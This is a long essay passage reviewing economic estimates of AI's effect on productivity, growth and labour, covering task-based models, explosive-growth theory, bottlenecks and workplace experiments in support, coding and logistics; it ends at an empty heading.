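Acemoglu's 23 per cent is now the least plausible figure, because he assumed that AI's costs would not fall for a decade, when they were already falling fast.

His exposure figure also looks low. The 2023 raters judged models that answered questions, while current systems also carry out long tasks on their own. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a measure of the tasks for which people already use Claude substantially at work. In late 2025 that measure came to about 14 per cent of American work, even though it covers only one company's model, counts assistance to a worker at half weight and ignores tasks with little use. It would be surprising if AI could help with only 20 per cent of work in the mid-2030s.

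The right cost saving to assume is harder to judge. *AI Economics* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the same framework to data from real conversations with Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06. But people bring Claude the work it is good at, so the average gain in those conversations probably exceeds the gain on exposed tasks in general. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios at about a quarter of the gain estimated from conversations, which is closer to the results of field trials.

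Use of AI, however, has not overtaken Acemoglu's numbers. His first two inputs multiply to 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI about one time in ten that they did a task it could help with, or for 1.4 per cent of all work. The one-in-ten figure is a rough guess, based on marking down the share of firms that use AI. Combined with their lowest figure for the gain per use, it implies that AI had raised TFP by about 0.25 per cent. That is too little to stand out in national statistics, but more than a third of what Acemoglu expected in a decade. His total could still prove right, but only if use less than triples from here or the gains turn out smaller than the trials suggest.

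Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gives Acemoglu's productivity estimate as roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade. According to Digital Today, Acemoglu said in May 2026 that his view was much the same as two years earlier and pointed out that studies had yet to show a clear effect on employment or layoffs. Those studies support his opinion about jobs better than his productivity estimate, since AI can make work cheaper without anyone losing a job.

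### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built their model to compare such disagreements. It distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, the individual contracts reviewed. AI may be able to do the task while people still review most contracts without it. When people do use AI, the result is either augmentation, where a worker does the job faster, or automation, where AI does the whole job.

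The TFP gain is again approximately the product of four numbers. In the middle scenario AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks by 2030, people use it in 40 per cent of the instances of those tasks, and each use lowers cost by 0.45 in logarithms, equivalent to a productivity gain of 57 per cent. Labour's share is 60 per cent, so the result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent. The simulation allows shares of spending to change, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and gives a slightly smaller gain. The difference grows with the size of the change, and in the extreme scenario the product is 14.4 per cent while the simulation gives 13.4 per cent.

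In the model, AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations, the management, professional, sales and office jobs that employ 62 per cent of American workers. People who lose these jobs must look for others, often in occupations where their experience is of little use, and unemployment rises while they search.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
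| Share of their instances done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
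| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains into annual rates of 0.12 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The modest rate is nearly double Acemoglu's, and the substantial rate is somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. Only the extreme scenario passes the economists' threshold for transformative AI of 3 to 5 per cent TFP growth a year, reaching 7.3 per cent in its final year, compared with 2.3 per cent in the substantial scenario.

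The model comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, and several of its inputs come from records of how people use Claude, the company's AI. Anthropic has an interest in large estimates because it sells AI, although it also published a scenario with little effect and another with mass unemployment. Korinek and colleagues list every assumption, and anyone can change the main ones in an online version. They thank outside economists for comments, including Acemoglu, David Autor, Ben Moll, Emi Nakamura, Pascual Restrepo and David Romer. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the company did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and reports criticisms it has yet to address. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one predicted less than the data already showed.

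Moll has since given his own view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). He and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they call economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That is close to the substantial scenario, as are the median American's answers in a survey published with the model. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so growth figures from 2026 are little help in judging which is nearest.

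### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 per cent higher in 2030 and GDP is 8.3 per cent higher. Most of the GDP gain comes from extra capital. Automated work needs chips and data centres, and the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.0 per cent, which draws in investment until the capital stock is 13.8 per cent larger than it would have been. Capital earns a little over 40 per cent of income, so by growth accounting the extra capital adds roughly 5.5 points to GDP. TFP adds about 3 points, and higher unemployment subtracts half a point.

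The 8.3 per cent and Acemoglu's 0.66 therefore measure different things. Part of the GDP gain comes from extra capital, and somebody has to save or borrow to pay for the data centres.

### How workers and owners divide the gain

Automation and augmentation raise TFP equally in the model if they save the same amount per instance, but they distribute income differently. A lawyer who reviews a contract with AI's help still earns a fee, but if AI reviews the contract alone, the whole payment goes to the owners of the software and computers, even if the firm saved little by switching.

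In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, but the economy is 32 per cent larger. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital earn 81 per cent more, and so receive practically the entire gain.

This balance depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, meaning that investors provide 3 per cent more capital for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. If it were 1, capital would stay scarce and expensive, and their figures imply that total labour income would end up about 17 per cent lower than without AI. Labour income would be about 17 per cent higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return. It is therefore unclear from the model whether workers as a whole would gain from very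 rapid automation. On some measures, the workers' share in the United States would also start below the conventional 60 per cent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that it hit a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The totals also don't show a large transfer between workers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose more than a fifth of their jobs, and pay in the remaining jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI. Pay in all other occupations is 34 per cent higher than it would be without AI, because a richer economy has more demand for workers such as builders and nurses, and AI cannot do their work. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If their pay fell immediately to the level at which firms would hire them all, it would drop by 42 per cent, with hardly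 any extra unemployment. If it adjusted very slowly, it would not drop at all, but 24 per cent of them would be out of work.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost combined. The economy's gain is nearly three times these workers' loss, so it could fund the transfers, but no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

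Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too gloomy. He argues that a retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting, and that governments could help workers by taxing consumption more and wages less. He also notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, when the economy was shrinking. These are good arguments about a ten-year transition, but Tabarrok concedes that retirement and career choice would do little by 2030, when they would be needed in the extreme scenario.

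### What the sum leaves out

Adding up tasks captures the cheaper production of existing goods and services but misses new products and new ways of organising work. An economist who applied the formula to electric motors in 1900 would have counted the energy they saved and missed the larger gains from redesigned factories. For a general-purpose technology, the gains the formula leaves out could exceed those it counts, though it also ignores the cost and delay of reorganising.

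The 2026 model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and its optimistic results for manual workers depend on this omission. If robots could build and repair, GDP would rise further, but the scarcity that raises builders' wages would disappear. The model does not account for laid-off workers spending less either, which would cause further layoffs.

Each scenario also estimates income on the assumption that no catastrophe occurs, so even the 32 per cent gain cannot show whether building such AI quickly is worth the risk.

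The model includes research, but its effect is tiny. Spending on research is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so a larger economy funds more of it, and in the extreme scenario research input ends up about a third higher. If it stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 per cent larger, but most of that increase would take decades because each new idea is harder to find than the last. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 per cent larger. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. In their model, discoveries make workers more productive but never improve AI, which rules out the explosive growth that some other models produce.

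## Growth models in which AI also does research

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The higher figures come from models with a feedback loop, in which AI raises output, the extra output pays for more AI and research, and the research improves AI. Economists on both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether real economies contain something the loop cannot speed up.

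### When machines replace workers

Investment alone cannot normally keep an economy growing fast, because it can add machines but not workers. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth lorry and almost nothing from its twentieth.

If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Suppose a machine that replaces a worker costs $100,000 and produces $100,000 worth of goods a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If people save 30 per cent of output and spend it on machines, the stock of machines grows by 30 − 10, or 20 per cent a year, and output grows at the same rate. If research then halves the price of a machine, the same savings buy twice as many machines, and growth rises to 60 − 10, or 50 per cent a year.

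Even full automation would not guarantee fast growth. If each machine took three years to produce goods worth its price, savings would only just pay for replacing worn-out machines, and the economy would not grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI could make growth about ten times faster. One is scale. Doubling an economy's workers and machines roughly doubles its output even if nobody learns anything new. But twice as many workers also include twice as many inventors, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output also fed a larger population, which then produced even more. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI would restore it, because firms could use extra output to make chips that run more AI workers.

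Their second reason is that a workforce of AI systems could grow far faster than a human population. The third is the jump in output if AI took over many tasks within a few years. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This conclusion assumes AI that can broadly replace human labour, and it is weaker than a claim that explosive growth is likely.

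### The idea production function

Research strengthens the loop only if new ideas keep coming. The economist Charles Jones gave the standard equation for this in 1995:

growth rate of ideas = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With λ at 1 and β at 2, a research workforce that grows by 2 per cent a year can sustain 1 per cent annual growth in ideas. If the workforce stops growing, growth in ideas slows towards zero.

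Now suppose that AI does the research, and that each doubling of the stock of ideas also doubles research effort because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings take when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
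| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the first row, the doubling times shorten so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth keeps accelerating but output stays finite at every date. Output cannot become infinite in reality, so a Type II result means the equation leaves out some limit, such as energy, that would constrain output first.

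The outcome also depends on how many things the loop improves. If AI companies use their extra income to buy twice as many chips each time ideas double, research effort quadruples, which moves the loop from the third row of the table to the first. A loop that fades when AI improves only its own software could therefore accelerate if it also included chip production, though that would require building factories.

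Researchers call a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses this and cites another 2026 paper on it, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), preliminary evidence suggests that automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. Those advances would be in what AI can do, and for the economy to follow, somebody would still have to build, test, approve and use what the AI designed.

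### The bottleneck reply

Automation has been going on since the spinning jenny, but growth in the richest countries has not exploded. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains this with bottlenecks, which it calls weak links. These are tasks that nobody can speed up, and they limit the gain from speeding up the others.

Take an economy that spends half its money on desk work and half on physical work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

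output = 1 ÷ (0.5/desk work + 0.5/physical work)

Suppose output equals 1 ÷ (0.5/D + 0.5/P), where D is the amount of desk work and P is the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes desk work free and unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Most of that gain comes early, since a tenfold increase in desk work already raises output to about 1.8. If the former desk workers also take up physical work, P doubles and output reaches 4.

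| Productivity of desk work | Output if workers stay put | Output if they can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

After that, better AI adds nothing. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so by the same formula unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent, or 4 per cent if everyone who used to write it found other work.

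Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Weak links affect research in their model too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers can do very quickly, though people must still decide which matrix to invert.

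Software development provides direct evidence of such bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity by more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes. This bottleneck may not last, since AI could also review code. Laboratory work may be harder to speed up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

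The size of the bottleneck effect depends heavily on the speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's paper for the figures of 4 per cent more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Their paper also contains a scenario in which machines improve at every task as fast as computer chips have. In that scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 despite the bottlenecks, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

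### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas, whose baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of 4 to 5 per cent, concede that nothing in standard theory keeps growth in single digits. They show that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce an explosion. Their objection is that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
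2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on personal services, scarce materials and other things it cannot supply.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The second assumption fails if the bottleneck reply is right. A family that gets legal advice and entertainment almost free may spend the savings on a seaside house or a human tutor, and AI can't easily produce more of either.

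*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that mass automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, which could leave the return on AI innovation too low to cover its cost. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through related models and concludes that displaced workers' lost spending probably would not make the economy shrink. He thinks it could hold growth near the bottom of current forecasts, though governments have ways to counteract it.

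The fourth assumption connects the benefits of AI with its dangers. Charles Jones points out that weak links delay the gains, because most of them must be removed before growth accelerates. He adds that they may also bring harm sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough. One person who used AI to hack the financial system could do great damage long before AI had automated most of the economy.

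Explosive growth may be more likely than the need for all five conditions makes it seem. If each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would also help to automate everything else. The fifth condition may not be necessary. In the machine economy described earlier, output grew by 20 per cent a year without research, because each machine produced output worth its own price in a year.

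Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a lot, is predicting growth of only 4.7 per cent a year.

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
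| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 per cent or more. The table shows how much growth these rates imply, and if the early years were slow, later growth would have to be even faster to reach the same totals. The table helps catch careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about AI, since someone in 1750 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

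Moll has bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so the odds imply a 20 per cent chance that it wins. The bet covers less than the essay does, because Moll would win even if growth ran at 12 per cent from 2030 onwards, which he and Imas call extremely unlikely. The odds may understate how confident MacAskill's side is, since it would collect its winnings in a world where most people had suddenly become richer.

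### What the other side answers

Those who expect explosive growth can accept the bottleneck arithmetic and still predict large gains in output. In the worked example, AI took over half of all work. If it takes over a share *s* and the workers move to what remains, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)². That doubles output when AI does 30 per cent of the work, quadruples it at 50 per cent and multiplies it by 100 at 90 per cent. The ceiling on output therefore rises faster as AI takes over the last human tasks.

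Growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A doubling of output spread over 30 years adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, but the same doubling over three years means growth of 26 per cent a year, even if growth then stops. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a similar result from GATE, the group's model of AI investment and automation. Annual growth could exceed 20 per cent once AI had automated 30 per cent of useful tasks, though growth above 30 per cent required automating close to 50 to 70 per cent of them. How early the acceleration came surprised the group. Such results make the speed of automation at least as important as its eventual extent, but that speed is largely an assumption.

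The two sides differ most about physical work. The worked example assumes that people will always have to do it. But once desk work is free, all spending goes to physical work, so a machine that halves the cost of a physical task saves twice as large a share of total spending as before. Companies would then have a strong incentive to assign their AI engineers to robotics. If the robots could also build robots, the economy would come to resemble the one in which machines do everything, and human labor would no longer limit growth.

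This is the best answer to Jones and Tonetti, because it explains why weak links might not stay weak. But strengthening them takes time, because engineers have to test robots in the real world, where physical tests can't be sped up, and someone must first mine the metal and build the factories.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Hermle, Benjamin Jones and colleagues, analyzes 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), it estimates that if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, computer science and statistics could produce up to 15 times more research. Chemistry and biology would produce only three or four times more, because experiments would limit them. Wide adoption of AI's current abilities could double output in some fields. By the simple formula above, a fourfold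 gain corresponds to AI doing half the work and a 15-fold gain to about three-quarters. These scenarios come from a company that sells AI to researchers, and more research output may not mean proportionally more useful ideas.

Optimists also appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu argued that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with industry, and that many countries have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. His opponent warned that models become less reliable the further they are taken from the conditions they were built for. Catch-up growth shows that a society can build factories and move workers fast enough to grow at that rate, but those countries were adopting existing technology, which is much easier than inventing new technology.

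### Competence, coordination and the size of firms

A large AI workforce must also be able to coordinate. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers work together. All three work at Google DeepMind. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

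The main example is a small economy of coders and writers. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer the reverse, and every product needs both skills. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which has the same elasticity of 0.5 as the bottleneck example. Either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would beat each of these people individually but still produce less per head than the human team, if it coordinated no better. This is one reason AI can outscore the average worker on tests without displacing many firms.

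In the model, competence raises output per worker at every size of firm. Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Larger firms divide work more finely, but their members spend more effort keeping track of each other, so output per worker peaks at a best size:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of 6. At 0.95 the best size would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI that scores above 1 supercooperative.

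Rising competence changes who works in a firm and may shrink it, since a manager can do more with AI agents. But when coordination passes 1, a giant AI firm can suddenly outcompete human firms, limited only by how much customers will buy. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

It is unclear whether AI will cross that line. Copies of one model have the same internal settings, can pass on their complete working state and need not have careers to protect. But present systems coordinate badly. Among the studies that Imas and colleagues review, one found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of lost context, conflicting aims and poor checking. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Both studies date from 2025, so newer systems may do better. OpenAI's researchers still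 say that coordinating thousands of agents on open mathematical problems is difficult, because the agents tend to settle into working independently during training.

Poor coordination would also weaken the research loop. In the idea production function, λ measures how much progress extra research effort brings. A million AI researchers who all try the same approach would add little more than one, so λ would be low and the loop would be more likely to fade.

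### The quantities that would settle it

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) reduces AI's effect on any field of research to three measurable factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Existing tests of AI mostly measure productivity. In the paper's worked example, when workers could not move, raising AI's productivity from 100 times today's level to infinity added nothing noticeable, while extending AI to more tasks raised the maximum possible gain.

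Researchers can measure bottlenecks as Chen and Stratton did, by comparing the gain on a task with the gain in the finished product. If the gap narrows as AI takes over reviewing and testing, the bottlenecks are easing. If the gap persists through several generations of AI models, the lower forecasts become more credible.

The crucial comparison for the research loop is between λ and β, but there is little good data on either. EconoTimes reports on a chart, posted by Seb Krier, that compares AI spending with gains on an index of AI ability tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each $1 billion of spending bought 6.58 points in 2024 but 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026. The drop could reflect a falling return to research, a growing business, or both, because much of the spending pays for data centres that serve customers. A better measure would compare progress with the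 computing power and labour used for research alone.

For physical work, the figure to watch is how long a robot takes to earn back its price and the cost of the people who maintain it. In the machine economy, cutting that time from three years to one raised growth from zero to 20 per cent a year. Factories and warehouses could record this time well before there were enough robots to affect GDP.

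## Controlled experiments in offices, warehouses and transport

Every estimate of AI's economic effect needs a figure for how much time or money AI saves on a task. The best source for that figure is an experiment in a real workplace. Most of the well-known experiments took place in offices, where a firm can give a chatbot to half its staff in an afternoon. Logistics, the business of storing and moving goods, has fewer trials, but some cover thousands of products.

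### What a control group adds

Suppose an online shop installs AI forecasting in January and holds 20 per cent less stock by March. The software may have caused the drop, but shops hold less stock after Christmas anyway. If the shop instead randomly picks half of its products for the AI to manage, both halves go through the same season with the same customers. Any difference between them then comes from either the AI or chance.

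Many firms won't assign a tool to workers at random, but they often introduce it team by team because training takes time. Researchers can then compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. This staggered design works well if managers did not choose the first teams for a reason that also affects the teams' results.

When the groups differ from the start, researchers usually compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If stock falls from 60 days' worth of sales to 48 for AI-managed products, and from 50 to 44 for the rest, the estimated effect of AI is a reduction of 12 − 6 = 6 days. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. This is doubtful when managers give the AI their worst-performing products, because those products' poor results were partly bad luck and tend to improve anyway.

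### Customer support

In the best-known office study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, a company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, so agents who were still waiting for it served as the comparison. Across 5,179 agents, those with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled gained about 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The economists attribute this to the assistant having learned from the best agents' chats and passed their habits on to everyone else. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, adds that customers were happier and fewer agents quit.

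An average can also hide losses for some workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment among Alibaba's customer-service staff, whom the researchers divided into five groups. Three groups responded 6 to 13 per cent faster when they used an AI assistant, and one showed no clear change. The fifth became 9 per cent slower, and its customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

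### Programming

Programmers have taken part in more trials than almost any other profession, and the results conflict. In a 2024 trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues timed 96 engineers on a complex task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). Those with AI took about 21 per cent less time, though the margin of error was large.

A year later METR got the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and even after finishing they believed it had saved 20 per cent.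 The sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower. Still, the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval that also included no effect.

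METR called these results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, for $50 an hour instead of the $150 that the first trial paid. Recruiting for such trials gets harder as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so the true gain is probably larger than METR's estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It estimated that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

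The largest recent study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), avoids that problem by using records instead of volunteers. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their work. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the current year's apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

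| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between writing code and publishing it. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces the economists checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. In the earlier worked example, which used an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free desk work doubled output. At 0.25, with the same equal shares, it would add only 26 per cent.

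Developers chose when to adopt these tools and may have done so just as a busy period began, which would exaggerate the effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their data also exclude most software that firms write for internal use. Even so, the 30 per cent rise in releases is more useful to an economist than the 17-fold rise in lines of code.

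### Very large software rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

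In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a larger project, in which GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its AI coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept publishing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about $120,000 and three weeks of Toub's time, against an estimated year or two for a whole team. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, and that no human read all 800,000 lines.

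These results differ so much from METR's mainly because the tasks were different. In a rewrite, the old program fully specifies what the new one must do, and a computer can check the result. Bun's test suite makes about a million checks, so the agents could find and correct their mistakes without asking anyone. METR's developers had to make changes that nobody had specified so exactly. Engineer's Codex makes the same distinction between rewrites and new software, where people often discover what they want by trial and error. The models also differed. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, more than a year newer than the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 used in METR's first trial.

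The case reports are weaker evidence in other ways. Nobody did the same rewrite by hand for comparison, and people seldom write up projects that failed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Willison provided some outside confirmation for Bun when he inspected a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found signs of the new version. But these objections can't explain away a result this large. Even if Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years were ten times too high, the job would have taken one engineer about 15 weeks by hand.

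The rewrite gave Bun's owners a program that runs 2 to 5 per cent faster and has 128 fewer bugs, after the team fixed 19 new faults that the port introduced. It did not save them three years of salaries, because the realistic alternative, according to Sumner, was never to do it.

Days of such high output occur in ordinary work, but they are rare. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. AI models estimated these times, so they are approximate.

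### The decisions in logistics

Before a kettle reaches a customer, someone has to forecast how many people will want one, decide how many to stock and where, choose a box, plan the van's route and move the kettle. Software can do the first four tasks by itself, but moving the kettle takes a person or a machine.

Stock is the best-studied of these decisions because ordering too many kettles ties up capital and shelf space, and ordering too few loses sales. If a lost sale costs the shop £9 and an unsold kettle costs £1, the shop should hold enough to meet demand 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent, of the time. If weekly demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, the target is 90 kettles. Under a "base-stock" rule, the shop then orders the difference between the target and what it already has in stock or on order.

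Shops traditionally forecast demand first and then put the forecast into a formula of this kind. The newer systems use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network places orders in simulations built from past sales and is adjusted towards orders that score higher. The network can take account of promotions, seasons and slow suppliers without anyone writing a rule for each.

### Learned inventory systems

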